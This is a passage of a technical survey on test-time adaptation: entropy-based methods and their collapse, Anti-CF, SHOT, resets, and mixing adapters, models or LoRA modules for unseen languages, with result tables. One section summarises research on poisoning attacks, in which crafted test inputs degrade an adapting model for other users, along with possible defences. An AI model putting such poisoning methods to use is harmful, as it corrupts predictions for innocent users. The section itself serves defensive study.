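In both phases, the test embeddings formed tighter clusters in more than 98% of cases. Early on, these clusters stayed close to the class averages, and tighter clustering went with higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.70). Later, the clusters drifted away from the averages, and accuracy fell as the distance grew (a correlation of −0.79). The classifier's final layer still uses boundaries based on where the original classes were, so it misclassifies embeddings that have moved.

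The same study suggests that improving doubtful predictions does not depend entirely on confident, correct ones. Press and colleagues removed every image that the classifier initially got right, 45% of the set, and adapted the classifier on the rest. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they removed nothing. Wrong predictions can evidently help to group similar images, at least for a while. It is not known whether text embeddings go through the same two phases.

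### Anti-CF: staying close to the source model

Anti-CF (Anti-Collapse Fast test-time adaptation), the method that Su and colleagues propose, adds a penalty for moving away from the source model's predictions. With p_s for the source model's probabilities and p_a for the adapted model's, the loss, averaged over a batch, is

L = (1 − α) H(p_a) + α KL(p_s ‖ p_a).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_k p_s,k log(p_s,k / p_a,k), which is zero when the two distributions agree. Its gradient with respect to the adapted model's logits is p_a − p_s, so the pull towards the source model grows with the disagreement. In a collapsed model the entropy gradient is close to zero, so most of the gradient comes from the KL term.

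How well this works depends on α. In the two-class example, α = 0.5 stops b at about 0.85, before any answer changes, but α = 0.2 still lets it pass 2. On NaturalQA, α = 0.1 was enough to raise the exact match score of XLM-R base to 42.69%, from 1.42% with α = 0. Larger values gave between 43.75% and 44.20%, even when the loss almost entirely rewarded copying the source model. The penalty therefore prevented the collapse there, but minimising entropy contributed very little.

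Computing both distributions would normally take two models and two forward passes. Su and colleagues instead freeze the source model and attach a small side network to it, with only one adapter for every two layers. Each adapter receives the sum of those two layers' outputs and the previous adapter's output:

s_i = Adapter_i(s_{i−1} + h_{2i} + h_{2i+1}).

One forward pass then produces the source prediction at the top of the main network and the adapted prediction at the end of the side network. Gradients flow only through the adapters, so adaptation doesn't require storing the main network's intermediate results or backpropagating through it.

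The table below gives exact-match scores for the large XLM-R model. It includes EATA, which skips uncertain inputs, and SAR, which also favours flat regions of the loss.

| Method | Synthetic noise | Natural noise | XQuAD | MLQA | Domains | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 65.55 | 64.17 | 63.15 | 54.40 | 46.17 | 12.4 ms |
| Tent | 70.07 | 67.21 | 63.66 | 54.50 | 27.65 | 26.3 ms |
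| EATA | 70.59 | 68.37 | 63.65 | 54.60 | 24.87 | 29.9 ms |
| SAR | 69.29 | 67.70 | 63.52 | 54.43 | 46.41 | 52.5 ms |
| Online imitation | 69.83 | 68.22 | 63.86 | 54.77 | 40.98 | 66.4 ms |
| Anti-CF | 71.53 | 69.28 | 63.78 | 54.93 | 46.24 | 15.4 ms |

Of the adaptation methods compared here, only Anti-CF never lowered exact match for any of the three source models. SAR did not collapse on the domain sets with the large model, but it lowered the base model's score on them from 40.12 to 31.71. On BLOOM-1.7b, Anti-CF reached 50.70 on synthetic noise and 49.83 on natural noise, a gain of about two points, compared with less than one for Tent. Anti-CF also avoided collapse on the reordered RockNER test, with an F1 of 58.0.

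On the base model, Anti-CF's reported speed-up over other adaptation methods ranges from 1.8 times against Tent to 4.4 times against online imitation learning. Anti-CF is about 24% slower than plain inference. On the large model, it uses 7.1 GB of memory, half as much as Tent and 1.2 GB more than plain inference.

Some of Anti-CF's gain on noisy questions may come from the side network's initial training. The side network starts with random weights, so Su and colleagues first train it for one epoch on the SQuAD validation set. The questions in XQuAD and *NoiseQA* come from that set, so the side network has probably trained on clean copies of test questions. This can't explain most of the improvement, because Tent and EATA gained 4.5 to 5 points on synthetic noise without this training, but it could explain Anti-CF's lead of about one point over EATA. Anti-CF gained only 0.5 points on MLQA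 and 0.1 points on the domain sets.

The penalty also keeps the gain on the domain sets near zero. Su and colleagues acknowledge that a source model is often poor under distribution shift, and that staying close to it limits what adaptation can achieve. Ye and colleagues gained between 3 and 4 points on these sets with methods that could move further from the source model, although they chose some settings separately for each test set.

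### Consistent predictions under perturbation

Largely the same group had earlier tried to stabilise the training signal rather than tie it to the source model. In *Test-Time Adaptation with Perturbation Consistency Learning*, Su, Ji and colleagues (2023) noticed that running Tent in training mode switches on dropout, which randomly sets some features to zero. The networks in Tent's original image experiments had no dropout layers, but language models do, so their predictions fluctuate and Tent trains them on those fluctuations. On *NoiseQA*, Tent improved steadily as the group lowered the dropout rate.

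Their method turns dropout off in the main network and perturbs only the final features h, by applying dropout to them and adding random noise. The classifier then makes one prediction p from h and another, p′, from the perturbed features, and the loss is

L = KL(p′ ‖ p).

Perturbation consistency runs the most compute-intensive part of the network only once. Averaged over NoiseQA, XQuAD and MLQA, it raised the large model's exact match from 61.69 to 64.85, compared with 63.53 for Tent and 64.77 for online imitation learning. The base model scored 58.91 without adaptation, 60.03 with perturbation consistency, 57.16 with Tent and 60.46 with online imitation. It processed 105 samples per second with perturbation consistency, 12 with online imitation and 226 without adaptation.

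When the base and large models, both trained with xTune, adapted to one XQuAD language after another without a reset, Tent scored below the unadapted model and perturbation consistency scored above it. But perturbation consistency can introduce errors as well as correct them. On RockNER, it corrected 1,432 names that BERT had got wrong and introduced errors in 985 that BERT had got right. Tent corrected 1,002 and introduced errors in 1,038.

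This loss does not push the model towards confidence, which removes the main cause of collapse. But a constant prediction would still minimise it, because p′ and p would then be identical. Su and colleagues did not test the method on the domain sets where Tent collapsed.

### Selecting inputs, flattening the loss and limiting confidence

EATA leaves the entropy loss as it is and changes which inputs contribute to it. As Seto, Theobald and colleagues (2023), in *REALM*, write it, each input x gets the weight

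S(x) = exp(λ − H(x)) if H(x) < λ and cos(f(x), m) < d, and 0 otherwise.

EATA skips inputs whose predictions are uncertain or resemble a running average of earlier predictions. The second filter keeps repetitive inputs from dominating the updates. EATA also penalises large changes to weights that mattered for the source data.

The entropy condition may do harm on long passages, because the windows that pass it are likely to be those where the model confidently predicts "no answer". The redundancy condition might have countered this, but Su and colleagues left it out as unsuitable for text, so they tested an incomplete version of EATA. Chen and colleagues object to filtering more generally. A threshold that suits one domain may not suit another, and a constant confident answer still minimises the loss on the inputs that remain, however few.

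Filtering also slows adaptation. In image experiments with one image per update, Seto and colleagues found that EATA used only about 20% of a corrupted ImageNet set. Their alternative, REALM, applies a function to the entropy that reduces the influence of uncertain inputs without removing it:

ρ(H) = C · (|α − 2| / α) · [(H / (λ|α − 2|) + 1)^{α/2} − 1].

Here α sets the shape of the curve, λ its scale and C its overall size. The method adjusts α and λ during adaptation. At their starting values for ImageNet, an image whose prediction is spread evenly over all 1,000 classes still has about 45% of the influence of one with a fully confident prediction. Average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption was 30.6% without adaptation, 21.5% with Tent, 34.5% with SAR, 36.5% with EATA and 37.8% with REALM.

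SAR combines an entropy filter with a search for flat regions of the loss, where a small error in the weights makes little difference. It minimises the worst entropy within a small distance r of the current weights,

min_θ max_{‖ε‖ ≤ r} H(x; θ + ε),

which requires a second gradient computation and roughly doubles the time per step compared with Tent. According to *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), even this can fail in extremely hard cases, so SAR also includes a recovery scheme. A newer version, SAR², adds penalties on redundant features and on features that favour some classes over others.

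COME limits how confident the model can become. Xu and colleagues describe its loss as a conservative substitute for entropy. COME represents uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Niu and colleagues report that the accompanying analysis uses lower bounds on entropy to rule out overconfident solutions.

Chen and colleagues' own method, ZeroSiam, reaches a similar result by adding a small linear layer before the classifier. It computes one prediction p_o with this layer and another, p_r, without it, and minimises

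L = H(p_o) + D(p_o, p_r),

where D is a symmetric form of the KL divergence and its gradient does not pass through p_r. The extra layer picks up the easy shortcuts first, and D then penalises the resulting gap between the predictions. Under their assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that entropy settles above a positive minimum instead of falling to zero. On images with artificial snow, Tent's logits grew rapidly, while ZeroSiam's levelled off.

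### Averaging over altered copies

MEMO, the method of Zhang and colleagues that minimises the entropy of an average over altered copies, has the loss

L = H( (1/N) Σ_n p(y | a_n(x)) ),

where a_1, …, a_N are random alterations of the input x. For images these can be crops or changes of colour. Alterations of text more easily change its meaning.

*Addressing Distribution Shift at Test Time in Pre-trained Language Models* (Singh and Ortega, 2022) describes MEMO-CL, which makes 20 reworded versions of a text using synonyms and machine paraphrases. It discards versions whose predicted probability differs from the original's by more than 0.1, takes a gradient step on the rest and then answers. Unlike MEMO, it keeps the updated weights for later inputs.

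Singh and Ortega tested it on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, using a small language model with an average accuracy of 92.3%. Averaging the predictions over the copies with learned weights, without changing the model, added 1.4 points. MEMO added 1.6, MEMO-CL 2.4, and MEMO-CL with the filter 2.9. Accuracy on the demographic group with the lowest accuracy rose from 53.7% to 55.3%. At 10 seconds per comment, however, the 133,782 test comments would take more than 15 days on their four-processor machine.

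The loss does not prevent collapse either, because if a model always gives the same answer, its predictions also agree across all copies of an input. Seto and colleagues saw this collapse when they ran MEMO on corrupted images without resetting it.

### Diverse predictions, and a test on English dialects

SHOT addresses the constant answer directly. It rewards confidence on each input but diversity across inputs:

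L = (1/n) Σ_i H(p_i) − H(p̄),

where p̄ is the average prediction. A constant confident answer makes both terms zero, whereas confident answers spread over K classes lower the loss to −log K. SHOT also freezes the source classifier, adapts the features below it and trains on pseudo-labels.

The diversity term favours equal use of all classes, which would be wrong for long passages, where "no answer" is the most common label. It also weakens when it is most needed, when all predictions are nearly alike. Kang and Guo show that the negative of this loss equals the average KL divergence between each prediction and p̄, which is then close to zero, however lopsided the predictions are.

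Their remedy is to estimate a reference distribution π over the classes from the first few batches, before any update, and to minimise

L = (1/n) Σ_i H(p_i) + λ KL(p̄ ‖ π).

The estimate uses only the model's ranking of the classes, because corruption distorts the probabilities more than the ranking. On corrupted images, this method was the most accurate in 20 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark.

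In *Harnessing Test-time Adaptation for NLU tasks Involving Dialects of English*, Nguyen, Joshi and Salim (2025) applied SHOT to text. They trained classifiers on top of a frozen language model using Standard American English, then adapted them to test sets that a program had rewritten in other dialects using grammatical rules. In CoLA, the classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical; in SST-2, whether a film review is positive; and in RTE, whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives scores before and after adaptation.

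| Task | Indian English | Nigerian English | Singaporean English |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 15.55 → 18.28 | 19.51 → 21.53 | 5.46 → 8.92 |
| SST-2 | 87.52 → 87.89 | 88.01 → 88.89 | 86.39 → 86.64 |
| RTE | 58.57 → 59.76 | 58.96 → 60.16 | 58.17 → 58.96 |

All nine scores rose, but most gains were small. The RTE scores are all multiples of 1/251, which implies about 251 examples per dialect, so each RTE gain amounts to two or three examples. When the source model was trained on one of the other dialects instead, SHOT raised 11 of 18 scores, left one unchanged and lowered six, by up to 3.18 points.

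Nguyen and colleagues conclude that SHOT helps more when the dialectal gap (the drop in score from Standard American English to the dialect) is wider. They report a correlation of 0.8455 between gap and gain across nine pairs. CoLA scores range from −1 to 1, so they halved the CoLA gaps to match the other tasks' scale, but they did not halve the CoLA gains. Halving both lowers the correlation to 0.52, which could easily arise by chance with nine points. In both SST-2 and RTE, the dialect with the widest gap had the smallest gain. The results therefore support a modest benefit for models trained on standard English, but not the claim that larger shifts bring larger benefits.

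### Resetting the model

RDumb simply restores the source model at fixed intervals:

θ_t = θ_0 whenever t is a multiple of 1,000.

Resetting the model periodically limits how long damage can build up, but it also discards any useful adaptation. The interval has to suit the stream. Tent collapsed on NaturalQA within about 300 batches, so a reset after 1,000 would come too late. A *NoiseQA* set has only about 150 batches of eight questions, so it would end before that reset.

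A system could reset the model when its estimated accuracy drops, instead of at a fixed interval. Press and colleagues estimate a classifier's accuracy by adapting it and counting how many of 1,000 fixed images change their predicted class, giving more weight to predictions that were initially confident. Many changes suggest that accuracy was low before adaptation. Across 23 image datasets, the estimates were off by 5.75 percentage points on average. Converting this weighted count into an accuracy estimate requires some labelled data from other shifts, but none from the current one.

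### What theory establishes

Niu and colleagues conclude from their review that test-time adaptation has no universal guarantee. Each result they collect depends on a particular objective, update rule or kind of stream.

Adaptation can fail because of its training signal. In a simple model with two bell-shaped classes, pseudo-labels derived from the original training loss can lead to a nearly optimal classifier, while hard pseudo-labels, which treat the top prediction as certain, can fail. Other work relates long-term collapse to the error rate of the pseudo-labels, the structure of the classes and the speed of updating. The error of self-training is bounded when a stream changes gradually in small shifts, but a stream of user questions can change abruptly.

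Proofs that exclude constant or overconfident predictions, such as those for COME and ZeroSiam, do not show that the remaining predictions are correct. Statistical monitors aim to detect harm instead of preventing it. They can limit the rate of false alarms over an indefinitely long stream, provided that the quantity they track is informative about the true error. Entropy alone may not meet this condition, because a collapsed model has very low entropy.

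### Poisoned test inputs

An adapting model learns from whatever its users submit, including inputs designed to damage it. Researchers have studied this mainly on image classifiers. An ordinary adversarial example causes an error only on the altered input. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) describes an attack in which malicious inputs cause errors on other, unaltered inputs in the same batch. The attacker needs no access to the training data, only the ability to submit test inputs.

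*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) found that crafted inputs also made predictions worse for later, innocent users of models that adapted with Tent, EATA or SAR. Filtering inputs and seeking flat regions of the loss are therefore not sufficient protection. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) found that even a low share of poisoned inputs, scattered through the stream, could degrade a model significantly.

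Defences remain limited. *MedBN* (2024) found that earlier defences had little effect and proposed replacing the mean with the median in batch normalisation statistics, since a few extreme inputs shift a median less. Language models have no batch statistics, but an attacker could still affect how the model handles other users' inputs through gradient updates to shared weights. Restoring the source model between users prevents this, but then no user benefits from what the model learned on another's inputs.

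## Combining adapters and models from several sources for an unseen language or domain

The methods above adapt a single model by changing its weights. A developer who has several trained modules can instead leave them unchanged and adapt only how much each one contributes. The modules can be adapters, LoRA corrections or complete models, each trained on a different language, task or subject. If an input comes from a language or domain that none of them covers, the developer has to estimate the right proportions from the input itself or from user feedback.

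### Language adapters and task adapters

Many language-processing tasks have plenty of labelled data in English and almost none in other languages. In 2020, Jonas Pfeiffer and colleagues proposed MAD-X, which transfers a task from English to another language by training the task and the language separately. It adds two adapters to each layer of a frozen multilingual model. The layer's output h passes through a language adapter L and then a task adapter T, giving T(L(h)). Each adapter projects the features down to fewer dimensions and back up.

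Developers first insert a language adapter for each language and train it on unlabelled text, usually by hiding words and having the model predict them. For each task, they then place a task adapter on top of the English language adapter and train only the task adapter, on labelled English examples. To perform the task in another language that has an adapter, such as Hindi, they replace the English adapter with that language's and keep the task adapter, so they need labelled examples only in English.

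Most languages have no adapter of their own. In 2021, AdapterHub, a public collection of adapters, covered about 50 languages. Even unlabelled text is hard to collect for dialects, because standard language identification tools do not cover many of them.

Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2021) found in *Efficient Test Time Adapter Ensembling for Low-resource Language Varieties* that, for an unseen language, using a related language's adapter did worse on average than keeping the English one. They tested named entity recognition, which marks names in a text, and part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The English adapter had an average F1 of 61.0 on names and 72.2 on tagging, compared with 59.7 and 70.6 for the best related adapter.

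One likely cause is that the task adapter has only received features from the English adapter, so features from another language adapter are a distribution shift. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained task adapters on top of other language adapters. Adding the English adapter to a mixture helped most when the task adapter had been trained on top of it. They also suspect that training on a single language makes a language adapter brittle when applied to another. An adapter for a related language can still perform best if the two languages are close enough. On tagging in Bhojpuri, the Hindi adapter scored 46.9 and the English one 39.5, and no combination of adapters beat the Hindi one.

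### Setting the weights for each sentence

The simplest combination runs R adapters side by side in every layer, the English one among them, and averages their outputs:

L_avg(h) = (1/R) Σ_i L_i(h).

EMEA (Entropy Minimized Ensemble of Adapters), the method that Wang and colleagues propose, replaces the equal shares with adjustable weights:

L_wavg(h) = Σ_i α_i L_i(h), with α_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i α_i = 1.

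It chooses the weights that lower H(x; α), the entropy of the label predictions summed over all the words of sentence x.

For each sentence, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Set every weight to 1/R.
2. Run the model and compute H.
3. Compute the gradient g_i of H with respect to each α_i and update α_i ← α_i − γg_i.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as desired, then run the model with the final weights and return its labels.

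The weights start from 1/R again for the next sentence, so the adaptation is episodic.

With two adapters, the only free number is α, the weight of the related adapter, because the English adapter gets 1 − α. Consider a sentence of two words, each either part of a name or not. For simplicity, we assume that mixing the adapters mixes their logits in the same proportion. The table gives the logit for "name" minus the logit for "not a name".

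| | Word 1 | Word 2 |
|---|---|---|
| English adapter alone | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Related adapter alone | 3.0 | −0.6 |
| Equal weights (α = 0.5) | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| After one step (α = 0.69) | 2.39 | −0.17 |

With equal weights, the model labels both words as names, word 2 with a probability of 0.52. The gradient of the entropy with respect to α is −0.42 for word 1 and +0.03 for word 2, or −0.39 in total. A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.5 therefore raises α from 0.5 to 0.69. Total entropy falls from 1.06 to 0.98, and the model now labels word 2 "not a name" with a probability of 0.54.

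The confident prediction for word 1 has changed the label of word 2, where the model was in doubt. This is an improvement if the related adapter suits the whole sentence, but a new error if that adapter only happens to be confident about word 1. If α had been adjusted on word 2 alone, it would have moved slightly the other way and the label would have stayed the same. EMEA minimises entropy over the words of a sentence together, as Tent does over a batch of images.

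The adapters stay frozen, and only the two or three mixing weights change. After any number of steps, the result is still a mixture of modules that each worked reasonably well before. In the example, the most extreme outcome is the related adapter on its own. The weights must sum to 1, so they can't scale up the logits without limit. Tent had neither of these limits when it collapsed on NaturalQA. EMEA can still produce bad weights, and if it did so for every sentence, it could do worse than any fixed adapter. But the weights are reset between sentences, so bad weights for one sentence don't affect the next.

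### Results on three groups of languages

Wang and colleagues tested on closely related languages in place of dialects, which had too few labelled datasets. They used mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, with task adapters trained on English. Each group of test languages had one related language with an adapter: Hindi for Marathi, Bengali, Tamil and Bhojpuri; Icelandic for Faroese, Norwegian and Danish; and Russian for Belarusian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian. The mixtures also contained the English adapter, plus an Arabic adapter in the Hindi group and a German one in the Icelandic group. The table gives F1 for named entity recognition, which was not tested on Bhojpuri.

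| Method | Hindi group | Icelandic group | Russian group | Average | Examples per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English adapter | 44.0 | 70.4 | 68.6 | 61.0 | 250 |
| Best related adapter | 43.1 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 59.7 | 250 |
| English adapter updated by entropy | 44.1 | 70.6 | 68.6 | 61.1 | 77 |
| Learned fusion | 47.2 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 61.8 | 200 |
| Plain average | 48.8 | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.9 | 200 |
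| EMEA, one step | 51.9 | 71.6 | 73.1 | 65.5 | 62 |
| EMEA, ten steps | 53.0 | 72.8 | 73.6 | 66.5 | 9 |

Averaging, which involves no adaptation, raised F1 by 2.9 points over the English adapter, slightly more than half of the total gain. Ten steps of entropy minimisation added another 2.6 points. The same entropy loss gained only 0.1 points when it updated the English adapter's parameters instead, so it was much more useful for choosing among existing adapters than for changing one.

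Learned fusion trains an attention mechanism to mix the adapters using only English labelled data, and it did worse than the English adapter on the Icelandic group. It lowered average tagging F1 from 72.2 to 71.6, while entropy updates to the English adapter raised it to 72.3. EMEA with ten steps improved on the plain average for both tagging and named entity recognition.

The gains were largest for the languages on which the model was weakest. The score for Bengali rose from 55.3 with the plain average to 63.2 with ten steps, while the score for Norwegian rose only from 74.0 to 74.9. In the Hindi and Icelandic groups, the English adapter received the largest weight on average, consistent with its better score when used alone. The Arabic adapter tended to contribute least to the Hindi group, perhaps because Arabic script differs from those of the test languages.

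EMEA was faster but less accurate when several sentences shared one set of weights, although even large batches beat the baseline. A single sentence already provides many predictions, and separate weights can adjust to differences between sentences.

The main drawback is speed. Ten steps make the model about 22 times slower than plain averaging, and seven times slower than a single step, for one more point of F1. A single step is a better compromise for most uses. Wang and colleagues chose the step size, γ = 10, on English validation data, so the method needed no labels in the test languages.

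They also measured how much text a new language adapter would need to match EMEA. Training from scratch on small amounts of text did poorly, so they continued training from the related language's adapter. The Norwegian adapter caught up with EMEA after about 100,000 items of text, but the Marathi adapter still lagged behind after the same amount.

### Learning the weights before refining them

EMEA starts from equal weights, even though some source languages are closer to the input than others, and its task adapter has only been trained on top of the English adapter. *ZGUL* (Rathore, Dhingra and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems by mixing language adapters during training as well as at test time. It uses labelled data from three or four source languages per language group, including English, and keeps the language adapters frozen.

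ZGUL computes two mixtures of the adapters in every layer. For the local mixture, an attention mechanism compares the layer's output for each token with the output of each adapter. The weights are

a = softmax((W_q q)ᵀ W_k K),

where q is the layer's output for the token, K contains the adapters' outputs, and training sets the matrices W_q and W_k. The global mixture compares 103 syntactic features of the input's language with those of the source languages, and uses the same weights for every token. This means that the system has to know which language it is reading. A linear layer merges the two mixtures and passes the result to the task adapter.

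At test time, ZGUL refines both sets of attention weights by the same kind of entropy descent as EMEA. The evaluation covered 15 languages that were missing from mBERT's pretraining data but use scripts found in that data. The table gives average F1. The first three rows use task adapters trained on several source languages, and the fourth gives the better of two baselines that don't mix adapters: fine-tuning the whole model, and a network that generates an adapter from a language's features.

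| Method | Germanic, tagging | Slavic, tagging | African, names | Indo-Aryan, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most closely related adapter | 50.3 | 55.2 | 48.0 | 61.8 |
| Plain average | 46.8 | 54.4 | 48.7 | 59.5 |
| EMEA | 50.3 | 55.2 | 50.8 | 61.1 |
| Better baseline without mixing | 52.2 | 55.8 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| ZGUL without entropy steps | 51.6 | 55.5 | 54.1 | 64.6 |
| ZGUL | 54.0 | 56.2 | 54.6 | 69.3 |

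Without its entropy steps, ZGUL would have scored below the better baseline in three of the four language groups. The steps added between 0.5 and 4.7 points. In the Germanic group, about three quarters of the improvement came from Gothic, where F1 rose from 14.9 to 20.2, which is still too low to be useful. The steps slightly lowered scores in two African languages, from 57.3 to 56.2 in Kinyarwanda and from 55.1 to 54.2 in Luganda. Rathore and colleagues suggest this may be because the model was confident in some wrong predictions.

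The first three rows qualify the earlier results for EMEA, because a single related adapter did as well as EMEA in the Germanic and Slavic groups and slightly better in the Indo-Aryan group. It also beat the plain average in all three. The training probably explains the difference from the earlier results. These task adapters were trained on top of several language adapters, so swapping in a related one no longer caused a mismatch, and averaging had less mismatch to correct.

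EMEA's weights also correlated only weakly with how closely the languages were related, so low entropy alone evidently does not identify the related language. Their correlation with a measure of syntactic and genetic similarity was between −0.01 and 0.23 across the four groups, compared with 0.57 to 0.93 for ZGUL's global weights. ZGUL's higher correlation is partly due to computing these weights from syntactic features, but its local weights don't use such features and still reached 0.85 for the Slavic group.

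Rathore and colleagues tuned the number of steps and the step size on the source language closest to each target. Tuning them on labelled data from the target language instead raised ZGUL's score by less than a point, from 54.0 to 54.9 in the Germanic group and from 56.2 to 56.7 in the Slavic group.

On average, text in the target language helps more than any weighting of source adapters. For the 12 languages that have a Wikipedia, continuing mBERT's pretraining on that text and adding an adapter for the language itself gave an average F1 of 67.0, compared with 58.2 for ZGUL without the text. Hausa, with 350,000 sentences, rose from 53.6 to 77.7, but Gothic, with only 2,000, fell from 20.2 to 17.9.

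### Choosing among whole models from user feedback

Running several adapters inside one model takes fairly little compute, but running five complete models takes five times as much as running one. In their experiments with simulated users, Ye and colleagues therefore had the system choose one source model at a time. They trained a model on each of six question answering domains, then adapted the other five models to each domain in turn. The system adapted using the simulated user's verdict on each answer, so it did not rely on unlabelled inputs alone.

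The choice is a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. For each batch of questions, the system uses the model k with the highest value of

μ̄_k + √(2 ln N / n_k),

where μ̄_k is the share of the model's answers that users accepted, n_k is the number of questions it has answered, and N is the total number so far. Suppose that after 1,000 questions, model A has answered 900 with 60% accepted, and model B has answered 100 with 50% accepted. Their scores are 0.72 and 0.87, so B gets the next batch because its success rate is less certain. The chosen model then trains on its accepted answers.

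This rule, called UCB (upper confidence bound), did no better than adapting the best single source model from the start. When the target was HotpotQA, UCB sent nearly 99% of the questions to one model, so the system was in effect adapting a single source. UCB found that model without labelled data, whereas the single-source baseline had used labelled development data to pick it. On some other targets, including NewsQA, UCB was slow to find the best model.

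The source models improved one another only when they trained on shared answers. In a variant called Co-UCB, two models answer each question, the user picks the better answer, and both models train on it. The table gives F1 scores for models based on XLM-R.

| Target domain | UCB | Co-UCB | Co-UCB without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.1 | 83.4 | 79.3 |
| HotpotQA | 69.1 | 70.0 | 69.1 |
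| NaturalQA | 62.0 | 65.5 | 61.4 |
| NewsQA | 55.1 | 59.7 | 51.9 |

Without sharing, comparing two models was no more useful than judging one, and often less useful. After adaptation, the system keeps only the better model, so it needs no further extra computation. The method depends on users giving careful feedback. When Ye and colleagues corrupted half of the preferences, adaptation of the XLM-R models soon failed.

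### Merging the weights of several models

Another way to avoid running several models is to average their weights, which gives one model with the usual running cost. Suppose that K developers have fine-tuned the same pretrained weights θ_pre for K tasks. The difference between a fine-tuned model and the original, T_k = θ_k − θ_pre, is the task vector, and a merged model is

θ = θ_pre + Σ_k λ_k T_k.

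The result is sensitive to the coefficients λ_k. *AdaMerging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) learns them by minimising entropy on unlabelled test inputs from all the tasks, using either one coefficient per task or one for each task and layer. Like EMEA, the method leaves the trained modules unchanged, but once learned, its coefficients stay the same for all inputs.

The evaluation used eight image classification tasks. The separate models averaged 90.5% accuracy, and a merged model with one shared coefficient averaged 69.1%. Learning one coefficient per task raised this to 71.1%, and learning one per layer for each task raised it to 80.1%, so most of the gain came from treating layers differently. Entropy was a good indicator of error on these tasks, as a prediction's entropy and its loss had a rank correlation of 0.87.

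Under distribution shift, the method raised average accuracy across tasks for all seven kinds of image corruption, but sometimes lowered accuracy on individual tasks. With impulse noise (random black and white pixels), accuracy on traffic signs rose from 40.4% to 77.5%, while accuracy on satellite images fell from 49.1% to 30.8%. Accuracy on satellite images also fell by more than 14 points with two other corruptions. Because the loss is a sum over tasks, confident predictions on one task can outweigh damage to another.

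Results on text are less encouraging. In *LiST*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran AdaMerging on GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. With Qwen3-8B it averaged 53.3, compared with 57.5 for the model without any modules and 70.9 for merging with a fixed coefficient. With DeepSeek-7B it averaged 53.4, above both the model without modules (39.6) and fixed-coefficient merging (43.8). A LoRA module trained for the task scored about 87 on either model. The developers of a competing method ran these tests and may have tuned AdaMerging less carefully than their own method, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

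### Weighting modules by similarity to the prompt

Instead of looking at the model's output, a system can compare the prompt with the data each module was trained on. Bertolissi, Hübotter and colleagues (2025), in *Local Mixtures of Experts*, divide a training corpus into 100 or more clusters of similar texts and train a LoRA module, or expert, on each. They describe a cluster by a vector φ_k, the normalised average of its texts' embeddings. For a prompt with embedding φ*, the method computes

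s_k = softmax(φ_k · φ* / β),

subtracts a small threshold τ from every weight, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. With τ = 0.01, for example, weights of 0.6, 0.395 and 0.005 become 0.605, 0.395 and 0. It then adds up the corrections with these weights, ΔW = Σ_k w_k B_k A_k, and generates the whole answer with the single merged correction.

They developed this as a cheap approximation to fine-tuning the model on texts retrieved for each prompt. For a single gradient step of size η, they prove that the outputs of the two models differ by at most

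ηLG(diam(D_x) + diam(D′)),

where D_x is the set of retrieved texts, D′ is the expert's cluster, diam is the largest distance between two texts in a set, and L and G measure how sharply the output and the gradients can change. The proof requires the two sets to share at least one text. It suggests using many small clusters, although in practice 1,000 clusters worked no better than 100.

The table gives perplexity for Llama-3.2-1B with 100 experts, where lower is better.

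| Method | Wikipedia | Python code |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.674 | 2.611 |
| Fine-tuned on the whole corpus | 7.849 | 2.581 |
| One expert | 7.669 | 2.552 |
| Three experts, merged | 7.571 | 2.519 |
| Ten experts, merged | 7.510 | 2.492 |
| Ten experts, predictions averaged | 7.509 | 2.464 |
| Fine-tuned on retrieved texts | 7.559 | 2.441 |

On Wikipedia, the closest expert alone gave 86% of the improvement over the original model that ten experts gave. Adding more experts helped only when they were weighted by similarity rather than equally. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, accuracy rose only slightly, from 48.1% after ordinary fine-tuning to 48.4% with one expert and 49.0% with fifteen.

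Bertolissi and colleagues also tried weighting the experts by entropy, so that those with the most confident predictions counted most. This gave about the same perplexity but required running every expert separately. Comparing embeddings takes about 5 milliseconds, and loading and merging ten experts takes another 110 milliseconds, about as long as generating 20 tokens. By comparison, a hundred gradient steps on retrieved texts take around 15 seconds.

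The test texts came from the same corpora as the training texts, so these results do not show how well the method works under distribution shift. The method also requires access to the training data in advance, whereas EMEA works with adapters published by others.

### When the pool contains the right module

If a pool contains a module trained for the task at hand, mixing in others can easily hurt performance. D Souza, Jackson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LoRAWeaver* with 48 LoRA modules, each trained on a different language task. They compared several signals for choosing modules for each query, with and without the matching module in the pool.

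The proposed method selects modules by the direction of their output. For each module and layer, it averages the layer's inputs over 20 of the module's training examples to get μ, then stores the direction of BAμ. For a new query with average input h, it computes BAh and measures the cosine of the angle between BAh and BAμ. A small angle means that the module changes the query in much the same way as it changes its own training examples. The method then mixes the three best-matching modules in each layer, with weights that depend on the cosines.

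The table gives average scores for two sizes of LLaMA-2.

| Signal | 7B, match in pool | 7B, no match | 13B, match in pool | 13B, no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the output | 50.2 | 47.7 | 56.9 | 54.5 |
| Size of the output, per token | 48.2 | 46.9 | 46.7 | 44.2 |
| Size of the output, per query | 46.0 | 45.6 | 50.9 | 49.8 |
| Entropy | 44.1 | 43.7 | 50.9 | 49.6 |
| KL divergence from the base model | 44.8 | 42.0 | 49.7 | 41.5 |
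| Trained retriever | 52.1 | 46.0 | 54.6 | 47.0 |
| Matching module alone | 58.2 | – | 62.7 | – |

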